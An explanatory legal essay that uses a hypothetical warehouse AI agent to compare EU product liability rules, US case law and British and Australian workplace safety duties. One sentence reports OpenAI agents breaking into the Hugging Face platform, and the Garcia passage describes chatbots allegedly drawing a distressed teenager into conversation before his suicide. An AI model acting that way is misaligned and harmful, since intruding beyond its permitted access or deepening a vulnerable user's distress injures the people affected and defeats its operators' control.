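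If the supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the picker proves an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. One example in the recitals is a product without the logging functions that the law requires. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

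The last presumption was written with AI in mind. It applies when a claimant, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because the case is technically or scientifically complex. She then has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, whereas many national courts normally demand a high degree of probability. Under the recitals, she need not explain how the AI system works or how its workings make her case difficult. The supplier may dispute that she faces such difficulties and try to rebut any of the presumptions.

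It is unclear how much easier this makes it for claimants to prove their case. The Directive sets no probability for "likely", so 50% may or may not be enough. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith suggests that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

Breaches of the AI Act can also help claimants. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), in *EU Trends and Developments*, point out that failure to meet the safety requirements for high-risk AI directly informs a court's judgment about whether a product is defective. But those requirements do not apply to employment systems until December 2027, so the picker cannot rely on them for the first year. The 2026 delay therefore weakened private claims as well as public enforcement.

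### What an injured person can recover

The picker can claim her medical costs and lost income. Whether she also gets money for pain and suffering depends on national law. The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, so a worker who develops diagnosed depression because of relentless monitoring could have a claim. It also covers the loss of data not used professionally and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes. The supplier cannot limit this liability through its contract with the warehouse.

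The Directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, so the warehouse company gets nothing for ruined stock or lost orders. Financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not create liability by themselves, although other laws may cover them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the new liability for injuries with the situation of JPMorgan's customers, who have to bear the losses caused by the bank's AI agent. The Directive does not cover such losses.

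These limits exclude many of the harms people fear from AI at work. An agent that gives older pickers fewer shifts may cost them thousands of euros without injuring anyone.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the new product rules and a companion AI Liability Directive, as Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025) explains in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*. Liability under the directive would have required fault, meaning carelessness or some other breach of duty, but the directive would have made that breach easier to connect to the harm.

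Suppose the warehouse company ignored the supplier's instructions and switched off a limit on the picking rate. In an ordinary negligence claim, the picker would have to prove that this breach led the agent to set the rate that injured her. Under the proposal, she would have had to prove the breach, show that it had probably influenced the agent's output, and prove that the output harmed her. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, unless the company rebutted this. Courts could also have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence.

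The Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal in February 2025 and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the decision to a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

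The withdrawal left people able to bring fault claims under national law, but without common rules to help them prove cases that product liability does not cover. The proposal would have applied to any kind of damage national law recognised, which could include discrimination, and to businesses that use AI as well as those that make it. Its coverage of businesses that use AI matters more for who can sue whom, because the surviving Directive is about makers. Nothing comparable helps a claimant whose complaint is about how an employer used a product that was not defective.

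The argument has resumed since AI agents from OpenAI broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. California has sued the company over the incident. In a European Parliament debate that October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Green members also wanted AI firms to be liable for harm from their models. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The interviewer in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also said the Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents.

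The AI Act may well be enough to regulate those agents, but it does not address compensation. A better argument against new liability rules is that no court has yet decided a case under the new Directive, and national negligence law might prove adequate. That is a reason to wait for evidence, but the evidence will come from injuries that people suffer in the meantime.

### American courts and the meaning of "product"

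In the United States, judges have had to decide for themselves whether AI is a product. Liability there is mainly a matter of state law, and many courts consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. It defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, and includes other items if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible property. Software does not fit this definition easily, and advice hardly fits it at all.

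*Rodgers v. Christie* concerned the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that New Jersey courts used to help decide whom to release before trial. A man whom a court had released allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers days later, and Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the score under the state's product liability law. A federal trial court dismissed her claim, and in 2020 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed. It held that the assessment was not a product because nobody distributed it commercially and because information, guidance and recommendations are not like tangible property. The decision is non-precedential, so it doesn't bind later courts, and the case ended before either court examined how well the score worked.

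Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer and Google, alleging among other things that the app did not check users' ages properly. In May 2025 a federal trial judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from the ideas or expressions within it.

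The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused the death. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury considered those questions and no appeals court reviewed the judge's distinction.

The distinction between an app's design and its expression is sensible but may be difficult to apply to a chatbot. Age checks belong to the app, and an opinion in a novel is plainly expression. A chatbot's tendency to encourage a distressed teenager to keep talking could be either, because the developer's design appears only in the chatbot's words. *Rodgers* and *Garcia* are easier to reconcile than they look, because the plaintiff in *Rodgers* objected to a score's recommendation to a judge, while the surviving claims in *Garcia* concerned how a company built something it offered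 to the public.

The warehouse agent is closer to the second case because it issues the roster itself and a business sells it. A version that only recommended a picking rate to a manager might be closer to the risk score. It would be strange if adding a manager who clicks "approve" removed the supplier's liability, and the EU's Directive avoids this result by naming software as a product.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would classify AI systems as products. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers in federal court, for example over a defective design or a failure to warn. Deployers could also be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It went to the Senate Judiciary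 Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### The case for strict liability, and a system used badly

A good argument for strict liability is that it gives suppliers a stronger incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose the June update causes two extra injuries a month in each of 50 warehouses, at an average cost of €20,000 per injury, or €2 million a month in total. A €100,000 simulation would have revealed the problem, but no other supplier runs one, so a court might well find that omitting it was not careless. Under a negligence rule, the supplier could skip the test and leave the pickers to bear the cost of their injuries. If the supplier has to pay regardless of fault, it has a strong reason to run the test and to look for other precautions that no judge would have thought of.

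Fairness is another argument for no-fault liability. The supplier profits from the agent and can insure against claims, then spread the cost across its customers. The picker chose neither the agent nor the update. The Directive's recitals call no-fault liability the "sole means" of fairly apportioning the risks of modern technological production.

But the maker does not pay for every injury involving its product. Someone still has to prove a defect, and judging a design usually means asking whether it could reasonably have been safer. This brings back some of the inquiry into carelessness that strict liability was meant to avoid. The incentives are also weaker than calculated if most injured pickers never claim, perhaps because they attribute their injuries to existing back problems.

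The hardest case for strict liability is a good system that somebody misuses. Suppose the supplier built in a safe limit on the picking rate and a stop button that any supervisor could press. The warehouse manager disables the limit before the Christmas rush, stacks pallets in the aisles and disciplines anyone who slows down. Three people are hurt. The supplier might still be liable if it made the limit too easy to disable, since foreseeable use includes some misuse. If the supplier took sensible steps to prevent this, the agent was probably not defective, and the pickers have no product claim, however badly the company treated them.

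The Directive deals well with accidents caused by both a defective agent and a reckless manager. It makes the supplier liable to the pickers only if the agent was defective, but the manager's recklessness does not then reduce that liability. A court may reduce it only for the fault of the injured person or of somebody for whom that person is responsible.

The same limit applies to a risk score like the one in *Rodgers*. If the score correctly gives a group of defendants a 5% chance of committing a violent crime, about five in every 100 of those released will commit one. Each crime gravely harms the victim, but none of them proves that the score was defective. The serious mistakes may be the court's, such as releasing people without supervision or treating the score as a verdict. A victim would therefore have trouble recovering damages from the software's maker, even under a law that calls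 the software a product.

### Compensation and prosecution

A successful product claim compensates the picker, which a safety prosecution generally doesn't do, since any fine goes to the state. She can also bring the claim against a supplier in another country that has never visited the warehouse. But an award of €15,000 covers only her injury and doesn't require anyone to move the pallets. The warehouse company was not the defendant, so it can keep operating as before.

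A prosecution under work safety law can concern the pallets, the disabled limit and the threats of discipline, whether or not the software is defective. It can also begin before anyone is injured, because exposing workers to a risk can itself be an offence. But the prosecutor must prove the case to a criminal standard, and a public authority with many other workplaces to inspect decides whether to bring it.

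The Directive leaves workers' compensation schemes in place and lets an insurer that has taken over an injured person's legal rights bring the product claim. This could make liability more effective than if pickers had to sue software companies on their own. An insurer that covers 60 warehouses can notice that injuries rose in all of those using the June version, and it can afford an expert to find out why.

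## The duty to run a safe system of work

Until 1974, British law protected workers mainly through detailed rules about physical things, such as which parts of a machine a factory had to fence off. A government inquiry concluded that more rules of this kind would do little to prevent accidents, and Parliament responded with a general duty to run work safely. Australian law later followed the same model. The European Union and the United States also have general duties, but these differ in who must protect whom, and how far.

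### Why Britain stopped relying on detailed rules

The government appointed the inquiry in May 1970, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain. Its chairman, Lord Robens, also headed the National Coal Board, and his appointment was controversial. In 1966 a heap of the Board's mining waste had slid onto the village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. The official tribunal strongly criticised both the Board and Robens.

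Britain had usually made safety law by responding to one disaster at a time. Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, gives an example from 1862, when the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the only mineshaft. The accident trapped 204 miners, who suffocated. Two years later, a law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. It was a good rule because every mine with one shaft faced the same danger and a second shaft dealt with it.

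By 1970 there were about 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations, and they could not keep up with industry. Ashton (2022) reports in *Reflections on Robens* that a new regulation took five years on average to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. At the five-year average, a rule drafted in response to the warehouse agent's June update would take effect about 60 versions later.

According to Ashton, five out of six accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act happened without anyone breaking a specific regulation, so most of them might have happened even with perfect compliance. Legislators had concentrated on machinery, ventilation and lighting, and had neglected training, consultation and the way firms organised work. The committee also thought that having so many detailed rules encouraged apathy, because people came to see safety as a matter for inspectors. It wanted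 the main responsibility to lie with those who create the risks and those who work with them.

The committee reported in July 1972 and proposed a single Act stating the basic principles of safety responsibility. Regulations would set broad objectives, and voluntary standards and codes of practice would cover the details wherever possible. Hansard's *HC Deb 19 July 1972* (1972), the official record of Parliament, shows that the committee also recommended one national authority in place of the tangle of inspectorates.

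The Trades Union Congress, which represented most British unions, had told the committee that it wanted more inspectors and higher fines, and that it did not want a general duty to replace specific requirements. According to the historian Chris Sirrs, whom Ashton cites, the committee quickly dismissed these views. The unions had some reason to worry because, as Cullen points out, specific rules make it easier for a business to know what the law expects and for an inspector to prove a breach. An inspector can simply count mineshafts, but has to use judgment to decide whether a warehouse works its people too fast. The unions nevertheless came to see the proposals as an improvement and joined employers in asking the government to legislate quickly.

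### Four general duties

Section 2 of the resulting law, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty expressly includes safe "systems of work", along with safe equipment and premises, information, training and supervision. Section 3 protects non-employees whose health or safety the employer's business may affect. In the warehouse, these could include delivery drivers and temporary agency pickers.

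Section 19 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act places a similar duty on a person conducting a business or undertaking (PCBU). The model Act has legal force only where a parliament has enacted it, as most Australian parliaments have. The duty covers employees, contractors, agency staff and anyone else whose work the business influences or directs, so a company can't avoid it by calling its pickers self-employed. Safe Work Australia notes that "health" includes psychological health. Its *Guide to the Model Work Health and Safety Act* adds that several parties can hold the same duty at once and that none can transfer it. The warehouse and the employment agency would therefore each owe a duty to an agency picker.

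In the EU, Directive 89/391 requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to their work. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, employers may not pass the cost of safety measures on to workers, and they remain responsible even if they hire outside safety experts. The Directive has no general exception for precautions that cost too much, but in 2007 the EU's highest court rejected a challenge to Britain's rule limiting the employer's duty to what is "reasonably practicable".

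The American duty is narrower. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires an employer to keep its workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm to its employees. Fast, heavy lifting is a well-known danger in warehousing, but a hazard that arises from an unfamiliar combination of software, deliveries and aisles may not be "recognized" until it has hurt several people.

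| Law | Who owes the duty | To whom | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: 1974 Act, sections 2 and 3 | Employers, and some self-employed people under section 3 | Employees, and others whom the business may affect | What is reasonably practicable, which the defendant must disprove |
| Australia: model Act, section 19 | PCBUs | Workers of all kinds, and others whom the work may put at risk | What is reasonably practicable, which the prosecutor must prove |
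| EU: Directive 89/391 | Employers | Their workers | States may make exceptions for certain unforeseeable or unavoidable events |
| US: general duty clause | Employers | Their employees | Recognised, serious hazards that the employer could feasibly reduce |

The burden of proof matters when nobody fully understands the equipment. In Britain, once the prosecutor has shown that the pickers faced a risk, the company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In Australia, the prosecutor must prove that the company could reasonably have done more, which may require working out how the agent could have been made safer.

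### Finding and controlling the risk

A manager can't tell from a general duty what to do first. Cullen thought there was some merit in the complaint that the 1974 Act gave little guidance on how to fulfil section 2. Regulations in 1992 partly addressed this by requiring employers to assess their risks. Employers in Britain, Australia and the EU now follow much the same cycle.

The manager starts by identifying hazards. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes a hazard, which is something that can cause harm, from a risk, which is the likelihood that it will, together with how bad the harm would be. Rushing through a crowded aisle with a heavy box is a hazard. To find it, the manager needs to walk the floor at three in the afternoon as well as read the supplier's instructions.

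Assessing the risk means asking who could get hurt, how often and how badly. New or slower pickers may face a much higher risk than average. The manager doesn't need a precise probability to see this, and most workplace assessments rely on experience and common sense.

The manager then chooses controls in a set order of preference. The best option is to eliminate the hazard, perhaps by using a conveyor to carry the boxes. If that is not reasonably practicable, the company can substitute something less dangerous, such as smaller boxes. Engineering controls come next, such as a barrier between pickers and restocking trolleys or a software limit that supervisors cannot raise. Administrative controls, such as training and extra breaks, rank lower because they depend on people following them on a busy day. Protective equipment comes last, and though gloves and boots protect hands and feet, they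 don't prevent back strain.

The EU's Directive is unusually explicit about the pace of work. Its principles of prevention require employers to adapt work to the individual, especially to reduce "work at a predetermined work-rate". The drafters were presumably thinking of assembly lines in 1989, but the phrase fits the warehouse agent just as well.

Employers must also consult their workers. In Britain, recognised trade unions appoint safety representatives for employers to consult. In Australia, workers elect health and safety representatives, who can order colleagues to stop dangerous work once trained. If an Australian business has a safety committee, management can choose no more than half its members. Consultation is useful because pickers know things that logs don't record. For example, they may be skipping the stepladder to save ten seconds, or lifting a box alone when it needs two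 people.

Finally, the business monitors its controls and revises them. Because injury figures arrive late, a sensible manager would also track missed breaks, near misses and how often supervisors override the agent. A trial of the June version on one shift might have shown the picking rate climbing within days. The business then repeats the cycle, because a new control can create a new hazard. For example, a cap on the afternoon rate could move the rush to the evening.

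### Directors and inspectors

A company can delegate all this work to a safety manager who has no influence, so the law also makes senior individuals responsible. Under section 37 of the British Act, a director or senior manager is guilty of the company's offence if it happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect.

Australian law goes further by giving company officers a duty of their own, which applies even if the company has committed no offence. Officers are, broadly, the people who take part in the business's major decisions. They must exercise "due diligence", which includes learning about the hazards of the business, making sure it has the resources and procedures to control them, and checking that it uses both. A director of the warehouse company should know that the agent sets the pace of work, without needing to understand neural networks, and should have asked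 by July why injuries had doubled.

Inspectors can also act before anyone is injured. A British or Australian inspector who believes that a business is breaking safety law can issue an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing the problem. For more serious dangers, the inspector can issue a prohibition notice, which stops the activity, immediately if necessary. In the warehouse, an improvement notice might require the company to assess each update before using it, and a prohibition notice might stop restocking in aisles where people are picking. The company can appeal against either notice. American inspectors can propose penalties and set deadlines for removing a hazard, but the government must go to a federal court to shut down imminently dangerous work against the employer's wishes.

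### How much safety is enough?

The usual test of what is reasonably practicable comes from a case about a death in a coal mine. A large part of the side of an underground roadway fell and killed a miner who was walking along it, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. According to CASCAIDr's summary of the case (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could avoid liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

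The Court of Appeal decided the case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner had a defence only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The Board had not proved this, so the widow won.

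The test can be written as an inequality. Let C be the net cost of a precaution, H the value of the harm that it can be expected to prevent, and D a disproportion factor greater than one. The business must take the precaution unless:

**C > D × H**

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, D would be one, and a business could reject any precaution that cost more than it saved. The *Edwards* test is deliberately weighted towards safety. HSE's guide gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

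*Edwards* was a claim for compensation, and SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that it was neither a criminal case nor a decision about the 1974 Act. But Parliament used the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", in that Act, and the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* explains that the earlier cases still influence how lawyers understand it. The Australian model Act includes gross disproportion in its definition of the phrase.

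### Should the warehouse cap its picking rate?

Suppose the warehouse is in Britain and its manager is considering a permanent cap on the picking rate. To send out the same number of parcels at the slower pace, the company would have to spend £384,000 a year on 12 extra pickers. Fewer picking errors would save it £24,000, so the net cost would be £360,000.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry copy of an HSE draft, allows a business to count continuing losses from slower production but requires it to subtract any savings. The business may count only its own costs, so the warehouse could not include the inconvenience to customers whose parcels arrive late.

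To estimate the cap's benefit, suppose it would bring injuries back down from four a month to two, preventing 24 a year. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the average cost to society of a non-fatal workplace injury at £10,000 for 2024/25, including the effect on the injured person's quality of life. The expected benefit is therefore £240,000 a year.

The cap would cost £120,000 more than the harm it prevents, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The disproportion factor changes the result. HSE has no formula for this factor, but its nuclear safety division starts from up to three for risks to workers. With a factor of three, the cap is reasonably practicable at any cost up to £720,000, so the company should adopt it.

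The answer depends heavily on how many injuries the cap prevents and how serious they are:

| Injuries prevented each year | Value of harm prevented (H) | Highest cost the company must bear (3 × H) | Must it adopt the £360,000 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of average severity | £240,000 | £720,000 | Yes |
| 12 of average severity | £120,000 | £360,000 | Yes, but only just |
| 24 with up to six days off work | £31,200 | £93,600 | No |
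| 24 with seven or more days off work | £1,094,400 | £3,283,200 | Yes |

HSE's average implies that about one injury in five keeps somebody off work for a week or more. Back and shoulder strains may well keep people off that long more often, which would strengthen the case for the cap.

Other precautions can weaken the case for the cap. Suppose the company moves its deliveries to the morning for £30,000 a year, and this alone prevents 14 of the 24 injuries. The cap would then prevent only ten more, worth £100,000, and the highest cost the company must bear for it would fall to £300,000. On these figures the company could refuse the cap. But HSE's draft checklist warns that estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that a business whose costs only narrowly exceed the limit has not made a compelling case. An inspector would probably also ask about a cheaper cap that applied only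 when the aisles were full.

The calculation also shows why the law can't leave the decision to the company's self-interest. Of the £10,000 average cost of an injury, the employer bears about £1,700. A company that cared only about profit would therefore pay no more than £40,800 a year to prevent all 24 injuries. The injured people bear most of the remaining cost. HSE estimates that workplace injuries and ill health in Britain cost £24.6 billion in 2024/25, of which individuals bore £14.5 billion and employers £4.6 billion.

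A calculation like this aids judgment but is not the legal test. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for refusing a precaution, or as a reason to depart from established good practice. If the industry had an accepted safe picking rate, the company would have to follow it or show that its own method worked at least as well. HSE expects most businesses to settle such questions by looking at good practice, without assigning a monetary value to back injuries.

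The method is weakest for rare disasters. The draft checklist gives the example of an explosion that could kill 20 people and injure 240, with a probability of one in 100,000 a year at a plant that will run for 25 years. The expected harm is £8,200 at 2003 values. Even with a factor of ten, the company might have to spend no more than about £82,000 to eliminate the danger. If the true probability were one in 1,000 a year, that limit would be £8.2 million. Chemical engineers can estimate such probabilities from decades of records, but nobody has comparable records for a new AI agent.

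### The case for a general duty

The main advantage of a general duty is that it already applies when a new technology arrives. Parliament passed the 1974 Act before most people had used a computer, but HSE says the Act covers AI at work because it sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must already assess and control the risks, whereas the EU's high-risk rules for the same software will not apply until December 2027.

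The duty also continues to apply when the software's use changes. If the company moves the agent to an older building with narrow aisles, the new arrangement must be safe from the first shift, and nobody has to decide whether the agent has undergone a "substantial modification". Article 6 of *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989) explicitly requires employers to be alert to the need to adjust their precautions as circumstances change.

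The standard of safety can also rise without a new law. Suppose that in November a software company starts selling a simulator that tests each update against a customer's own floor plan, for £5,000 a year. If it would prevent one average injury a year, it is worth buying even without a disproportion factor. A warehouse that was doing enough in October may therefore be breaking the law in December if it carries on as before.

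HSE says that businesses should review new controls from time to time, but it doesn't expect them to adopt every improvement or to match the few employers with the highest standards. It also accepts that modernising old plant may cost too much. That excuse will often be weaker for software, because a safe limit on the picking rate could be added in the next monthly update, while replacing a conveyor could take months and cost millions.

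The strongest objection to a general duty is that the people who have to meet it may know very little about the technology. For new technology without established good practice, HSE tells businesses to follow any good practice that does apply and then work out from first principles whether they should do more. An oil company has engineers who can do this, but a warehouse manager with 150 staff and a vague release note from the supplier may not know where to begin, and an inspector is unlikely to visit before the update goes live.

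Britain still needed detailed rules alongside the general duty. Cullen reports that in May 1994, almost 20 years after the Act came into force, the country still had 28 Acts and 367 sets of regulations on health and safety. Some predated the reform, but others were new, because businesses that handle lead or asbestos need more specific instructions than to be careful. HSE is now helping to develop benchmarks for AI for much the same reason. Until those benchmarks exist, a general duty can protect workers as long as businesses can find out what it requires of them.

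## What courts require of those who run hazardous work

A business can learn a good deal about its general duty from judgments that apply it. The most useful concern workplaces such as a coal mine, a dock, a chicken farm and a marine park. None involved AI, so anyone who relies on them in a case about the warehouse agent will have to argue by analogy. The two oldest are compensation claims, which depend on whether the employer took reasonable care. Most of the others are prosecutions under later, stricter safety statutes.

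### Why a competent manager is not enough

In the 1930s, a miner called English was working underground when the haulage machinery started. He was injured because he could not reach a manhole (a refuge in the tunnel wall) in time, according to isurv's *Wilsons and Clyde Coal Co Ltd v English*. He sued his employer, which replied that it had left safety to competent managers. A rule called common employment generally freed an employer from liability when one employee's carelessness injured another, so English would get nothing from the company if the manager counted as just another employee.

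The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for English in 1937. As Casemine's *Vicarious Liability Affirmed* explains, the judges held that common employment did not cover the provision of a safe system of work, and that appointing capable managers did not relieve the company of its duty. The UK Supreme Court has since said that such a "non-delegable" duty extends beyond being careful oneself to "procuring the careful performance of work delegated to others".

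The warehouse company therefore couldn't defeat a picker's claim by proving that it chose a reputable supplier and an experienced manager to configure the agent. It may delegate setting the picking rate, but it is still responsible for whether somebody does it with proper care. If everyone involved took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm, the picker might lose a negligence claim.

Another compensation claim, in 1943, clarified what belongs to the system of work. A dock labourer named Speed was working in a barge while his employer's crew loaded its cargo onto a steamship. *Speed v. Thomas Swift & Co., Ltd* (1943), in Lloyd's Law Reports, records that a hook caught part of the ship's rail and lifted it out of its sockets. The rail and some loose timber fell into the barge and injured him. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether the employer's system was at fault or a colleague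 had been momentarily careless, and it upheld Speed's award.

Lord Greene declined to define a system of work, but in the passage reproduced in *Speed v Swift* he included "the physical lay-out of the job", the sequence of tasks, warnings and special instructions. He added that an employer may have to modify the system to meet new circumstances. An instruction to pick faster would be part of the system whether it came from a foreman or a screen. A monthly update to an AI system is the sort of new circumstance he had in mind.

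Speed's accident is also an early example of something like an emergent hazard. The loose rail and the timber might have sat on the deck for weeks without hurting anyone, but they became dangerous because a man was working below them while a hook swung past. His employer had not built the ship or its rail but was responsible for having him work there.

### Work that somebody else does

An employer's responsibility can extend to the work of outside firms. In June 1990 the chemical company Associated Octel had shut its Ellesmere Port plant for annual maintenance, and a contractor was repairing a tank's lining. The Independent's *Employer guilty over injury to contractor* (1996) reports that one of the contractor's men, Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining with acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke and ignited the vapour. The fire burned him badly.

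Octel had a permit system for such jobs. Contractors filled in a form describing the work, and Octel's engineers decided what precautions it needed. The prosecution showed that people treated the system as a formality. Octel had supplied Cuthbert with protective clothing and a face mask, but not a closed container for the acetone, a special lamp or forced ventilation for the tank.

The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction, although Octel argued that it had no right to control how its contractors worked. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that section 3 of the 1974 Act makes an employer responsible for how it conducts its own undertaking, and that having a tank repaired was part of running a chemical plant. Octel therefore had to stipulate whatever conditions were needed for safety and were reasonably practicable.

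Setting shifts and the pace of work seems just as clearly part of running a warehouse, even if the agent that does it runs on a supplier's servers in another country. On Lord Hoffmann's reasoning, the company should use its contract with the supplier to demand terms such as advance notice of updates and a limit on the picking rate that the agent can't raise. The supplier's work in training the model is probably too remote from the warehouse to be part of the company's undertaking, though a court would treat that as a question of fact. Businesses that rely on human approval of AI decisions also risk repeating the problem with Octel's permit forms, because a manager who approves 30 rosters in a minute is not checking them.

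It is harder to say how far a business may rely on a specialist that knows more than it does. The High Court of Australia's *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012) concerned a chicken processor that hired one firm to catch birds on growers' farms and another to truck them to its plant. One night in December 2005, an unlicensed worker was using a forklift to move steel modules full of crates when one fell and killed Mario Azzopardi, who ran the haulage firm. A jury in the state of Victoria convicted Baiada of failing to provide a safe working environment.

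The High Court of Australia quashed Baiada's conviction and ordered a new trial. The trial judge should have told the jury that the prosecution had to prove hiring apparently skilled contractors was not enough. Baiada's reliance on the contractors mattered only as part of deciding what was reasonably practicable, and the judges did not accept that the company was simply "entitled" to rely on them. But showing that Baiada could have taken a further step that might have made the work safer did not by itself prove a breach.

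Two of the three judges in the lower court had thought that no jury could have acquitted Baiada on this ground. They gave four reasons: the contractors had no expertise in loading that Baiada lacked, the danger was obvious, the precautions were common sense, and giving safety instructions would have cost very little. The High Court would not let these reasons replace a properly directed jury's verdict, but it is worth asking whether they apply to AI.

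In the warehouse case, the supplier knows far more about its model than the company does, and the danger in the June version was not obvious. But any manager can see that hurried pickers and restocking trolleys might collide in a narrow aisle. The company could reasonably rely on the supplier to understand how the model forecasts demand, but much less so to understand how people move around the company's own building.

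Control may also be harder to establish than it was in *Baiada*. All the Australian judges who considered the point agreed that Baiada's contracts let it give safety directions to the loaders. A warehouse with a standard software subscription may have no power to direct its supplier, though it still controls its own aisles and can stop using the agent.

### Accidents that nobody can explain

Investigators may never find out exactly why an AI agent did something harmful, but British prosecutors do not necessarily need to prove the exact cause of harm to secure a conviction. In January 2003 a worker died while operating a dumper truck during construction work at a farm. According to Casemine's *R v Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others*, an investigation found shortcomings in how the firms managed safety, but nobody established the precise cause of the accident. A jury nonetheless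 convicted his employer, the principal contractor and a director of both companies.

The defendants argued that the prosecution should have had to identify and prove what they did wrong. In 2008 the House of Lords disagreed and dismissed their appeals. Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act require employers to achieve a result, so the prosecution has to prove only that the employer did not achieve it. The employer must then show, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more. Lord Hope thought that when somebody is injured at work, "the facts will speak for themselves". Where nobody has been harmed, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and will need more evidence.

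The Court of Appeal applied this in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), a case that closely resembles the June update. A nine-year-old boy visiting his grandparents' block of flats leaned through the gap between an electric gate and its pillar and pressed the exit button on the inside. The gate opened, narrowing the gap from 160 mm to about 110 mm, and crushed him.

EGS had installed the electrical parts. Its director had agreed the button's position assuming the gap would be much smaller, and he had no part in the later change to the pillar's design that made the button lethal. He saw the finished gap but did not recognise the danger. An industry witness accepted that installers commonly put the button there, and no standard prohibited it.

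The trial judge dismissed the safety charge because he thought the prosecution could not show that the risk was foreseeable. The Court of Appeal revived it, holding that the prosecution had to prove only a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful. It also revived a charge under rules on supplying machinery. The firm therefore faced two charges over the same gate. The work safety charge concerned whether the way it carried out the installation exposed people to risk, and the product charge concerned whether the machinery met essential safety requirements.

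The Court of Appeal gave foreseeability a larger role in two 2011 appeals, one about a death in a sweet factory and the other about a death during litter picking beside a main road. Veal, whose law firm acted in both, explains in *Controlled risks* that a jury may consider whether a danger was foreseeable when it decides whether there was a material risk. Foreseeability also affects what precautions were practicable, since a business can hardly guard against a danger nobody could foresee. But Lord Justice Hughes insisted that employers must "think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

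If the warehouse were in Britain, a prosecutor could therefore rely on the injuries in the crowded aisles without explaining why the June version prioritised large deliveries. The company could argue that nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour, but this defence would be weak if the company could have predicted that a new version might change the pace of work and had done nothing to watch for it.

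### SeaWorld and the unpredictable whale

The most instructive case for autonomous systems concerns a killer whale at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, Florida. On 24 February 2010, the trainer Dawn Brancheau was performing with the whale, Tilikum. She lay on a platform a few inches under the water, and Tilikum was supposed to copy her by rolling over. Instead he pulled her into the pool and would not let go. She died of drowning and traumatic injuries.

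The US Department of Labor cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause and proposed a $70,000 penalty for a wilful violation. An administrative judge reduced this to a serious violation and a $7,000 penalty because the department had not shown that SeaWorld was plainly indifferent to safety. The order to change the shows, which mattered more than the penalty, required SeaWorld to keep trainers behind barriers or at a minimum distance from the whales during performances, or to protect them equally well in some other way.

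SeaWorld appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost two to one in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Thomas E. Perez* (2014). The department had to prove four things: that the workplace presented a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that the hazard had caused or was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that there was a feasible way to remove or materially reduce it. SeaWorld disputed the second and fourth.

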